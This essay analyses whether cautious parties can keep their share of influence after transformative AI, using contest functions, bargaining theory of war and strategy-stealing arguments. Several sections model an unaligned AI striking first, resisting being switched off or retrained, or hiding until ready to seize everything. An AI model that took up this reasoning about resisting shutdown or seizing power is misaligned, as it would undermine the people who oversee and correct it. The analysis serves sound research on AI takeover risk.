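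A lead in AI isn't enough to produce things. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that once AI can do all mental work, physical capital such as computers and robots limits growth. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about 400 trillion dollars, or four times the world's yearly output. A company could buy only a small part of this, so it would have to build its own, using machines that make more machines. He supposes that the company acquires 1 trillion dollars' worth and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with 1 trillion × 2⁹, or 512 trillion dollars' worth, more than the rest of the world has.

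Davidson doubted this would happen. He estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, so 1 trillion dollars would grow to only about 1.7 trillion in nine months. Manufacturing today grows much more slowly. Factories make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, according to the research group Epoch AI, which describes the market's growth as steady but slow since the 1990s. A government would also have strong national security reasons to step in before a private company acquired that much industrial power.

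He later added a correction that somewhat improves the company's chances. He now thinks the relevant moment comes after a software intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve the software that AI runs on. As 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains, better algorithms allow more digital researchers to work at once, and these find still better algorithms, until the process runs into some other limit. Davidson estimated in March 2025 that this would most likely compress three years' worth of AI progress into one year, and possibly as much as ten years' worth.

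The company keeps its advantage in AI until progress slows and rivals can catch up. It therefore needs robots that double every month by the end of the explosion, rather than on the day it reaches AGI. By then its AI will be far more capable and will have had longer to experiment. In a comment, Davidson suggested that in the most plausible version, the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double every month at first and then faster. Growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion takes more than ten doublings, so doing it in six months would require an average doubling time of about 17 days. Davidson still thought this unlikely, though with less confidence than before.

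### Is a lead of six months enough?

The longest dispute in the comments on Davidson's essay was about how quickly others could copy the leader's technology. One commenter, who had helped write the forecast scenario AI 2027, argued that spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI makes one country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead is like a 50-year lead. Engineers elsewhere might need months to understand a new machine, and by then it would be obsolete. On this view, China, or perhaps even Israel, could use a six-month lead to outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

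Davidson asked why copying wouldn't speed up too, since it is easier to design something with a working example in front of you. Davidson assumed that other countries would also have powerful AI, either bought from the leader or only slightly worse. The commenter assumed that the leader would keep its best systems for itself, and that AI six months out of date would be of little use. Davidson's point seems right if the leader sells its best systems, but if it doesn't, a six-month lead is worth far more.

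They also disagreed about what happens once progress in AI software slows down. Davidson thought a country like Germany would then get AI nearly as good as the leader's, and would have time to catch up if industry still had years of fast growth ahead. The commenter expected industry to take off before software progress ended, which would leave the leader already owning more than half of the useful physical capital.

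Established companies might slow the leader down. Davidson pointed out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and make a deal with a competitor. The commenter thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it, or lure away its suppliers and staff. Davidson doubted hacking would work, because such firms keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. He also thought building a replacement would take many months.

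Neither Davidson nor the commenter could settle this with evidence, because the answer depends on how fast robots can multiply, and nobody has built the kind of robots they were discussing. Davidson said the commenter's strongest argument was that the leader might use sabotage to stop anyone else from developing comparable AI for years.

### When growth becomes a form of conflict

On Davidson's own account, economic dominance probably requires the leader to block the spread of technology. He presents dominance as achievable without aggression, but blocking technology is a form of sabotage and shouldn't count as peaceful growth. A ban on sales takes nothing that foreigners already own, but it makes both sides poorer to give one a larger share. In that respect it is much more like a negative-sum conflict than like trade, and the countries it targets would have good reason to regard it as hostile.

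They would also have reason to respond early. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss how producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. A government that expected to fall that far behind might prefer to fight or impose an embargo while it still could.

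Outgrowing a nuclear-armed country may not be enough to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to destroy its rivals' weapons before they could be used. That is speculative, and until it happens a poor country with a secure nuclear arsenal can keep its independence. But the arsenal wouldn't preserve its share of world output or give it a share of anything the leader claimed elsewhere.

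A restrained principal loses far more by delaying when growth is accelerating. If two equal economies grow steadily at 3 percent a year and one pauses for five years, its share of the total falls by only about 4 points. If growth accelerates until both double every year, and neither can copy the other, a five-year pause leaves the one that stopped with 3 percent of the total. Few defeats in war would reduce its share more, and this loss happens without any fighting. Forethought interviewed Binder about why competition makes it hard for anyone to keep choosing slow growth.

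The spread of technology could prevent most of this loss. A cautious country that can buy or copy what others develop during its pause starts again close to the frontier. A leader that refuses to impoverish friendly countries will let its technology spread and accept a smaller share, but a less scrupulous one may not. So a cautious country can keep its share of an accelerating economy only if the countries ahead of it are willing to sell their technology or can't stop it from copying them.

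## How can one conflict outweigh decades of growth?

Slightly slower growth takes a long time to add up to a large loss. A war can do the same damage in a few years, because a slightly weaker side may lose everything. The likelihood of this depends on how reliably the stronger side wins, which economists model with a simple formula.

Most economic theory assumes that people get what they want by producing and trading, and that property is secure at no cost. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first model, in 1954, of people choosing between producing things and seizing what others have produced. Few economists followed him. The formula for modelling conflict came from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, in which firms spend money to win government favours, such as a monopoly licence. Jack Hirshleifer saw that the same mathematics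 could describe lawsuits, strikes, elections and wars, and Skaperdas (2006) credits him with leading the economic study of conflict. In 1996, Skaperdas worked out which basic assumptions lead to formulas of this kind.

### The contest function

If one side puts effort x into a fight and the other puts in y, the first side wins with probability

p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

This is a contest function. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict, which is Hirshleifer's term in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) for how far superior force turns into success. Equal efforts give even odds whatever m is. If m is close to zero, unequal efforts also give nearly even odds, and as m grows towards infinity the larger force becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that Lanchester's equations, a standard model of combat, describe the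 case where m is infinite.

The parameter m can be thought of as a measure of how much luck matters. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution for the random factor, this gives the formula above. At m = 1, luck typically changes a side's performance by a factor of three or four. The typical change is about a quarter at m = 5 and about 6 percent at m = 20.

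Now take a restrained principal with as many soldiers and weapons as its rival. It refuses to strike first or to use weapons it hasn't tested, and so brings 10 percent less effective effort. Putting x = 0.9 and y = 1 into the formula gives its chance of winning. The growth-penalty formula has the same mathematical shape, so it's possible to work out how long a party growing a tenth more slowly than its rival would take to lose as much:

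| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with 10% less effort | Years of 3% growth that cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 36 |
| 5 | 37% | about 180 |
| 20 | 11% | about 710 |

So a very decisive war reduces the weaker side's influence by as much, on average, as seven centuries of slightly slower growth. The war is riskier, though, because a side with a 37 percent chance of winning everything will more often end up with nothing. Most people would rather have a guaranteed 37 percent share.

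Restraint may also bring an advantage. A party that never attacks first is usually the defender, and defenders often do better than expected from their numbers. Suppose the defender would win 60 percent of evenly matched fights. With 10 percent less effort than the attacker, it would win 47 percent of the time at m = 5, so defending would make up for most of the handicap. At m = 20, it would win only 15 percent of the time.

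High decisiveness endangers a restrained party mainly when the two sides are closely matched. In Christiano's example, humans hold 99 percent of resources and unaligned AI holds 1 percent. If both commit the same fraction of their resources and humans use theirs 10 percent less effectively, humans win 99 percent of the time when decisiveness (m) is 1 and almost always when it is 5.

Hirshleifer also proposed a different formula, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts and not on their ratio:

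p = 1 / (1 + eᵏ⁽ʸ⁻ˣ⁾)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and k sets how much a given difference matters. Under the ratio formula, a side that makes no effort loses everything if its opponent makes any, but under the difference formula it keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields where both sides know everything, and the difference formula suited wars with hiding places, poor information and tired victors.

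The difference formula is more favorable to losers, but under it a given percentage handicap matters more as forces grow. With k = 0.04, Hirshleifer's illustrative value, a side with 9 units against 10 wins 49 percent of the time. With 90 against 100 it wins 40 percent, and with 900 against 1,000 it wins less than 2 percent. If k stayed the same while economies grew, a side that was always 10 percent less effective would become steadily less likely to win.

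Nobody knows what m would be in a war over the long-run future. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates in 2007, and Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, found only a small literature. One of its main data sets covers battles from 1600 to 1989, most of which lasted no more than a day. The historians who rated each army's morale and leadership already knew who had won, which may have influenced their ratings.

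Even a good estimate of m for battles wouldn't tell us m for a whole war, because luck partly evens out over a long war. If a side has a 47 percent chance of winning each of 101 independent battles and needs to win most of them, it wins the war only about 30 percent of the time. The war is then equivalent to a single contest with m of about 8, even though each battle has m = 1. Luck would not even out this way in a war that ended with one surprise strike. The values 1, 5 and 20 for m illustrate what could happen, and there is no good evidence for choosing among them.

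### When the poor fight harder

So far both sides have committed the same fraction of their resources, but real opponents often don't. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. He argued that this happens because the poor have good reason to fight harder.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each side divides its resources between arms and production, then competes for everything both sides have produced. Spending more on arms raises a side's chance of winning but reduces the output to be won. If the sides are equally productive, each spends m/(m + 1) of the two sides' average resources on arms, where m measures how strongly the chance of winning depends on relative arms.

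Suppose one side has 120 units, the other has 80, and m = 1. The average is 100, and each side spends half of that, 50 units, on arms. That is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. The remaining 100 units go into production, and since the sides are equally armed, each can expect half the output. The poorer side started with 40 percent of the resources and ends with 50 percent of the income. It has little output of its own to give up by arming, and most of what it can win is its rival's output.

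The levelling is incomplete if the poorer side cannot match its rival's arms spending even by spending everything it has. To match it, the poorer side needs more than m/(m + 2) of the richer side's resources, which is a third at m = 1, 71 percent at m = 5 and 91 percent at m = 20.

The unaligned AI, with 1 unit against humanity's 99, is far below any of these limits, and its best choice is to put everything into arms. At m = 1, humans do best by putting 9 units into arms and 90 into production, which leaves the AI with a 10 percent chance of taking everything, ten times its share of the resources. At m = 5, humans need fewer than 3 units of arms to cut that chance to about 0.6 percent. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough.

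The side that is better at producing things can also be at a disadvantage. It gives up more output for each gun, so it acquires fewer. If one side is twice as productive as the other and m = 1, it wins only 41 percent of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, kings and knights lived better than the people who produced the most. The disadvantage of being productive also appears in more general versions of the model, but the levelling between rich and poor holds less generally. It depends on both sides caring only about averages and on neither needing the other's products. If either assumption fails, a side with more resources has a better chance of winning.

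The model's results are discouraging for a restrained principal. A poor party gains ground by arming more heavily than its rival, which a scrupulous party may refuse to do. A rich, productive party can't count on its wealth for protection unless it is willing to spend some of it on defence. Arming also uses up much of both sides' output. In the evenly matched case with m = 5, they spend five-sixths of everything they own on arms, even if they never fight.

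### Putting growth and conflict together

Suppose that peaceful growth would leave a restrained party with 45 percent of all influence. This is what remains of an initial half after billion-fold growth with a 1 percent growth penalty. But with probability q, a winner-take-all conflict decides everything instead, and the party wins it with probability p. Its expected share is

(1 − q) × 45% + q × p

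If q is 20 percent and m is 5, this gives 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 37%, or about 43 percent. If q is 50 percent and m is 20, it gives 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 11%, or about 28 percent. The table uses the same 10 percent handicap in fighting throughout:

| Chance of a decisive conflict (q) | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% | 41% | 28% |
| 80% | 47% | 39% | 18% |

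Conflict outweighs growth only if it is both likely and decisive. When m = 1, more conflict slightly helps the restrained party, because the outcome is nearly random and its 47 percent chance of winning is better than the 45 percent it would get from growth. If q is 20 percent, the restrained party loses at most 9 points on average, even if it is certain to lose any conflict.

The party's actual share can end up far from these averages. With q at 20 percent and m at 5, the party has an 80 percent chance of keeping its 45 percent, a 7 percent chance of getting everything, and a 13 percent chance of getting nothing.

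The calculation leaves out destruction, alliances, draws and partial victories. Most seriously, it treats growth and fighting power as independent, although a party that has grown more slowly usually has less to spend on weapons. Suppose the restrained side's share is already down to 45 percent when the war comes, each side arms in proportion to its wealth, and the restrained side is still 10 percent less effective. At m = 5, its chance of winning falls from 37 percent to 18 percent. With q at 20 percent, its expected share is then 40 percent instead of 43 percent.

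The link can also work the other way, because a party can grow fast by neglecting its defences. Growth can also affect the chance of war, because a country falling far behind may attack early. The table therefore can't show the effect of faster growth alone, since q would probably change as well.

### How force shapes peaceful agreements

An estimate of q based only on how often decisive wars happen would miss every case in which one side gave way because it expected to lose. The political scientists James Fearon, in a 1995 article, and Robert Powell helped develop a theory of war as a failure of bargaining, which explains why such cases matter.

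In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrates the theory with two sides that have equal chances of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over. By fighting, each can expect to get 40 percent of the original value (0.5 × 0.8). Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40 percent is better for both, so they have good reason to make a deal. But neither will accept less than it expects to get by fighting.

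The restrained party's position depends heavily on how decisive conflict is. Suppose it holds 45 percent of influence, its rival holds 55 percent, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total. At a decisiveness of m = 5, the rival would win 63 percent of the time and could expect about 50 percent of the original total from a war. That is less than the 55 percent the rival already holds, so it can't credibly threaten to fight, and the division that growth produced survives.

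At m = 20, the rival would win 89 percent of the time and could expect 71 percent from a war. It can therefore demand at least 16 points from the restrained party, which should agree because it can expect only about 9 percent from fighting. If it agrees, there is no war, but the threat of one has still moved more influence than the growth penalty did.

Counting wars therefore understates how much conflict decides. Peace doesn't necessarily reduce spending on arms, either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if two sides divide a disputed prize according to their chances of winning a war, each has the same reason to arm as if it expected to fight. They find that at least one other rule for dividing the prize would leave both sides better off.

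### Why rivals sometimes fight anyway

If a deal is always better than a war, wars need an explanation. One possible explanation is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, and each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning the rest. Each expects 48 percent of the original amount from fighting, so they can agree to an even split. If each thinks its chance is 70 percent, each expects 56 percent, and no division can give both that much.

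Two sides that disagree about who would win can't easily settle it by comparing evidence, because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it, since a side that seems stronger gets a better deal. A side may also be unable to prove its strength because its best weapons only work if they stay secret. Goldstein gives the Bay of Pigs invasion as an example of a side badly overestimating its chances.

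War can also happen when both sides know the odds perfectly. They may agree on a deal that would be better than fighting, but one of them can't trust the other to keep to it. This is a commitment problem, and a shift in power can cause one.

Suppose two countries, one of them declining, divide the same income in each of two rounds. The declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but would have only a 10 percent chance in the second round. A war now would destroy a fifth of the income in both rounds, and the winner would take the rest. By fighting now, the declining country can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.12 rounds' worth of income.

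If the declining country waits, its rival can give it all the income from the first round. But in the second round the rival could leave it with as little as 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The total of 1.08 is less than the 1.12 it can expect from attacking, so it attacks. The rival would promise to be more generous later, but nobody can make it keep the promise. If the declining country's later chance of winning were 30 percent, waiting could bring it up to 1.24, and a deal would be possible. Large, sudden shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than small ones.

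A country may fight a preventive war against a rising rival because the rival can't credibly commit not to use its future strength. Some scholars argue that Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from becoming stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Commitment problems can also arise when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. If one country gives another a strategically valuable hill, the country that gave it up will be weaker the next time they bargain.

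Caring about the distant future can also make war more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a victory can change the balance of power for a long time, whereas a settlement may have to be renegotiated repeatedly. Suppose two equal sides split one unit of income a year, and each spends 30 percent of its half on arms to keep the peace, which leaves it 0.35 to enjoy. A war would wipe out ten years of income, but the winner would then have the whole unit every year and no need to arm. Each side has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 0.5 a year after the war. A side that looks more than about 33 years ahead therefore does better, on average, by fighting.

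This complicates Christiano's hope that patient people will gain influence by saving. Their willingness to give up consumption now could also make them willing to fight a ruinous war for a permanent victory. Many patient people would refuse on moral grounds or because they don't want to risk losing everything, but their rivals may not have these reservations.

### Would humans and AI go to war?

Goldstein applies the bargaining theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, plan strategically, and have goals that conflict with human goals. He leaves out AI powerful enough to defeat humans while losing almost nothing, because it would have no need to bargain.

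Humans and AIs seem especially likely to disagree about their odds of winning. A test of how well an AI system answers questions doesn't show how well it would fight, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Both sides might be equally uncertain, but Goldstein argues that they could still disagree because they may analyse evidence very differently. People who think of AI as a tool that can't resist may also assume they are sure to win, and so never consider making a deal.

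Power may shift quickly too. AI systems improve as developers spend more on computing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve themselves. Humans might therefore expect any deal to become worse for them over time. Some of the most likely disputes would be about power, because letting an AI system improve itself, even to a limited degree, would strengthen it in the next negotiation, and accepting an off-switch would weaken it.

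Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe limits they never formally agreed on, such as not crossing a river, not using gas or not attacking each other's cities. These limits hold partly because each side can retaliate in kind. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so it's hard to see what limits would be equivalent. Goldstein suggests better ways to measure AI capabilities, caps on how fast those capabilities increase, and perhaps a territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica.

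Much of this also applies to people whose AI systems serve them faithfully. Two governments could misjudge the strength of each other's AI, and either could fear a sudden jump in the other's capabilities. They would still have cities and civilians, which would make it easier to agree on limits. Faithful AI advisers might also estimate the odds more accurately than generals have. That would reduce honest mistakes, but it wouldn't stop governments from bluffing or make their promises more credible.

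In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein look for a legal way to avoid conflict between humans and AIs. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. AI systems are currently property, so their owners can switch them off or retrain them at will. A system with goals of its own would have reason to strike first.

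A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably solve this. It takes something from humans and gives it to AI, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it later. It may also be impossible to make the right generous enough. If a one-sided attack brought humans 3,999 instead of 5,000, they would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

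Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could enforce a contract to exchange some computing time for a vaccine, but not a promise not to destroy humanity, since breaking it would leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, so both have a reason to stay at peace.

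Some evidence from humans suggests that trade can have this effect. In a randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this is far from showing that trade would restrain an AI system that could seize everything.

The model also depends heavily on how much the two sides value later trades. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and suggest that including it would generally only raise the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 5,000, the same as an attack. Two sides that made thousands of trades a day could probably get more than that from trading, though a side that expected the arrangement to end soon might not.

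The model may also undervalue conquest, because the traders keep earning while the conqueror's 5,000 never grows. A real conqueror could invest what it had taken, so peace would be the better choice only if trading with the other side brought in more than owning its resources. Even then, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

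They accept that the arrangement could fail if human labour lost all its value to AI, or if AI became strong enough to win while losing almost nothing. They expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than most people think, since even a far more capable AI might prefer to leave some tasks to humans. If trade stopped being worthwhile, humans might still deter an attack by threatening to destroy the resources the AI wanted to take.

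## Can a cautious party copy a rival that is willing to risk destruction?

A threat to destroy what both sides want works best for a party that might carry it out. A cautious party can build the same weapons as its rival, but its threats are less believable if everybody knows it would hate to follow through. This is a problem for Christiano's argument, because the mathematical result behind it assumes that nobody can destroy anything.

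### What Taylor proved

The result comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which analyzes a game where several players each choose an action and then receive a share of a prize. Shares can't be negative and always add up to one, so the game is unit-sum. It is also symmetric, meaning that if two players had swapped actions, they would have swapped shares.

Christiano's example becomes a game of this kind if the world consists of 100 groups of equal size, one unaligned AI and 99 human. If the AI acts partly at random, say by attacking one time in ten, each human group adopts the same odds and makes its own random choice. All 100 groups are then in the same position, and their shares add up to one, so the AI can expect a hundredth of the prize and the humans can expect the rest. The humans don't need to know which technologies will turn out to be valuable,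 because the answer affects every group alike.

Only the last step needs the shares to add up to a constant. Symmetry shows that the groups do equally well, but that would also be true if they all ended up with nothing. Suppose the AI's best strategy includes an experiment with a 1 percent chance of destroying everything. The world survives 99 percent of the time if only the AI runs it, but only 37 percent of the time if all 100 groups run it and the risks are independent. The humans would still own 99 percent of whatever was left, but on average that would be 36 percent of the original prize.

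The theorem's guarantee also holds only for majorities. Taylor describes another game in which players pick a number and those who pick the most popular one split the whole prize. A majority can agree in secret on a random number, and if there are enough numbers, a minority has almost no chance of guessing it. So a restrained country with a tenth of the world's resources has no guarantee of keeping any of them.

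A majority may even get less than its proportional share if it doesn't divide evenly into groups of the minority's size. In an example from the discussion of Taylor's theorem, five players start with a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. Two allies choose different colours. The other three, who are 60 percent of the players, do best by splitting two against one, but they still finish with only $2.50 of the $5. This 50 percent share is exactly what the theorem guarantees them.

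Taylor acknowledged another difficulty. To copy a strategy, the majority has to know something about it, and in the real world the right action depends on circumstances such as location. An instruction to seize the nearest mine doesn't help a group with no mines nearby. Taylor left open how one group could adapt another's strategy to its own situation. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) concludes that the theorems give Christiano's model rather weak support.

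### A guarantee for the wrong kind of world

The theorem is hard to reconcile with the idea that a party loses little by showing restraint. That idea relies on the total growing, while the theorem applies when the total is fixed. The theorem also protects the majority's share by having the majority copy whatever its rival does, including actions the majority thinks are wrong.

The two can be reconciled up to a point. If the number of stars people can eventually reach is almost fixed, as Christiano believes, the contest over the far future is unit-sum even though trade isn't. But if growth is only a way of getting more of a fixed total, a party that grows slowly gets less of it, and the theorem doesn't reduce that loss.

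If growth were entirely peaceful, the theorem would be unnecessary, because a party that invests like its rival earns the same return anyway. A guarantee would be most valuable in a conflict, but the total is also least likely to stay fixed then.

### Wei Dai's game

Wei Dai, who had questioned Christiano's assumption from the start, later made up a small game in which copying fails even though both players have the same moves. At most one of the players, A and B, can win, and both can lose. A would prefer to win but doesn't mind much if B does, while B cares only about winning.

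| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60 percent chance of winning. If B passes too, each player has an even chance of winning.

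The game can be solved by working backward from B's turn. Passing is worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, to B. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can predict that B will press if A passes, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders on the first move.

Nobody presses a button, and nothing of value is lost. But A has given up the whole prize. If both players had passed, A would have had an even chance of winning it.

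A's only disadvantage is that it cares what happens if B wins. If B's victory were worth less than 1.8 to A, A would press at once, with a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of disaster. If B were as mild as A and also got 2 from its rival's victory, both would pass. Each would then expect 2.5, and the contest would be fair and safe. A cautious player therefore does much worse against a reckless rival than against another cautious one.

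Some of this depends on who moves first and on the odds. A loses without a fight because A can surrender before B acts. If B moved first, B would press the button immediately, since A would never press it and passing would leave B with only an even chance of winning. The gamble also has to be better for B than a fair contest. If the button gave only a 45 percent chance of winning, both would pass.

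Dai attributes the problem to the game not being unit-sum. In a two-player unit-sum game, whatever one player loses, the other gains, so they can't both lose everything and neither can threaten to make that happen.

### Is the long run close enough to unit-sum?

Dai thought that the world, and technological races in particular, were obviously not zero-sum, and was puzzled that the assumption had so much influence among AI safety researchers. One reader agreed, adding that people often cite the assumption as if it were a theorem, although Christiano originally stated it hesitantly.

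The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Dai had mentioned as an example, defended a narrower claim. He wrote that if people solved alignment almost completely, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for longtermists (people who think the far future matters most), because they care mainly about long-run resources, and the amount of those is mostly fixed. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything it reaches. He also accepted that copying a rival might require very unpleasant measures, such as living in a sealed bunker and limiting contact with outside ideas.

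Dai replied that large wars could destroy or degrade a significant part of those resources. Even without a war, the possibility of one would let one side threaten mutual destruction in a negotiation, which the more altruistic side couldn't copy. Greenblatt thought that the parties could fairly easily negotiate their way out of a wasteful race to settle space. But Dai knew of no reason why easy negotiation should make copying work. Negotiation is easy in the game too, since the players immediately reach an outcome that neither could improve without hurting the other, yet that outcome gives B everything.

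I think the disagreement depends on whether anyone could still destroy a large part of the future once alignment was solved, and on how much the rivals' values overlap. A human government facing an AI that wants only paperclips might see the AI's victory as hardly better than extinction. It would then have little reason to surrender, and Dai's game would end in a dangerous gamble. Two human governments have more values in common, so each might much prefer the other's victory to the end of the world. The one with the stronger preference would be in A's position.

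Another commenter defended strategy-stealing as a concept without defending the assumption. In their experience, people who bring it up mostly want to know why it might fail in a particular case and how much that matters. They counted only two of Christiano's eleven problems as arising because the world isn't unit-sum. This is a fair defence of using the assumption as a checklist, though those two problems could matter more than the other nine.

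### Four ways conflict gets in the way of copying

Four of the problems on Christiano's list concern conflict directly. The first is that humans are fragile. An unaligned AI could attack people with pandemics or famine, or even strip the oxygen from the atmosphere, and people couldn't use these attacks against a machine. People's own AI systems would have to spend resources keeping them alive. Humans also need to survive, or at least leave good instructions for using their flexible influence.

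The outcome of bargaining can depend on what the parties value as well as on what they own, as in Dai's game. One proposed defence against threats is to refuse unfair demands some of the time. Suppose two parties are dividing 12 units, an even split is fair, and both get nothing if they disagree. If one demands 8, the other accepts with a probability of 70 percent. The demand is then worth only 5.6 on average, less than the 6 that a fair offer would bring. But the party using this defence runs a 30 percent risk of getting nothing, and the more it fears disaster, the harder it will find it to take that risk or to convince others that it will.

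Recklessness is a problem even when nobody makes a threat. Suppose two equal parties are racing for a powerful technology, and either can skip its safety tests. Skipping them adds a 10 percent risk of destroying everything but, if that doesn't happen, raises a party's chance of beating a careful rival from 50 to 80 percent. If only one party skips them, it wins 72 percent of the time and the careful party wins 18 percent. If both skip them, each wins about 40 percent of the time, and the risk of destruction rises to 19 percent.

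A party that cares only about winning will skip the tests too. But a party that considers its rival's victory 80 percent as good as its own does better to stay careful, even though its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 18 percent. Its expected value is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.72, or 0.76, if it stays careful and 0.73 if it copies its rival.

One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that small groups have especially strong reasons to gamble. They benefit from everyone else's efforts to prevent extinction but have less reason to contribute. If a group with 1 percent of influence can double its share by accepting a 5 percent risk of extinction, its expected share rises to 1.9 percent. A majority with 99 percent can gain at most one point, so taking the same risk would reduce its expected share to 95 percent or less.

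The last of the four problems is that people have scruples about the means they use. *Wei Dai's Shortform* gives a real example. Dai wants to have resources in a world with very advanced AI, in case they turn out to matter. One obvious way to get them is to invest in AI companies, but Dai thinks those companies are creating a serious risk of catastrophe and doesn't want to fund them.

As a substitute for investing in AI, Dai bet on the whole American stock market with options that pay off only if the S&P 500 rises very far. The option Dai described cost $78 and would return $10,000 if the index reached 20,000 by December 2029, but nothing if it stayed below 10,000. A scrupulous investor can therefore copy part of the strategy, but misses any gains that AI companies make without lifting the whole market that far. Dai later called this a failure to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI.

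### Copying a first strike

Some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a duel between two equally fast cowboys, one of whom plans to copy the other. The copier learns that the winning strategy is to shoot first only when his opponent shoots him. Similarly, if an unaligned AI or a small group of people could wipe out its opponents with a single strike that nobody could block, the victims could not copy the strategy.

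Another commenter replied that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, not that a party should wait to see what a rival does. The first commenter accepted this but pointed out that the attackers would hide until they were ready. Humans with 99 percent of the world's resources might not know they had an enemy, so they wouldn't know whom to strike.

Taylor's theorem can cover a first strike. Suppose each of the 100 groups is equally ready to wipe out the other 99 and take their resources undamaged. A human group would win 99 times out of 100, as the theorem implies, but it would have killed everyone in the other 98 human groups. A strategy can be equally good at winning influence for every group and still be one that hardly anybody would want to use.

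*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post on the economist's book about bargaining and deterrence, warns that a country with too great a capacity for surprise attack may provoke its enemy into attacking first. It also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's paradox that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that the country isn't preparing an attack.

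### When a majority doesn't need to copy

Christiano's best reply is that a majority can stop a minority from doing something without doing it itself. A city can protect its property without robbing burglars. If humans control 99 percent of resources, they can inspect laboratories, restrict dangerous materials and disarm anyone who threatens to use them. They can also punish people who gain influence by means the majority rejects. Taylor's game with the secret number gives this some formal support, since the majority there takes nearly everything by coordinating, far more than it would get by copying.

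This weakens the case against Christiano considerably when the reckless party is small and visible, but much less when it is hidden. The commenter who described the duel thought that a group with even 0.25 percent of the world's resources would have a high chance of success, because present technology strongly favours attackers. That figure was a guess, but if an AI with 1 percent is certain to attempt a strike that would give it everything, humans need a 99 percent chance of stopping it just to keep their 99 percent on average.

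The majority must also act together. Humans disagree with each other, and their laws and customs slow them down, while a single AI system might not have either problem. A cautious party that isn't part of a majority can't use this defence. If half the world is cautious and the other half isn't, neither half can police the other without risking the kind of war the cautious half wants to avoid.

### Coordination can prevent the damage and still leave a loser

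Carlsmith's hope that deals can end wasteful competition doesn't extend to competition that favours bad values, because the party that is winning may have no reason to want a deal.

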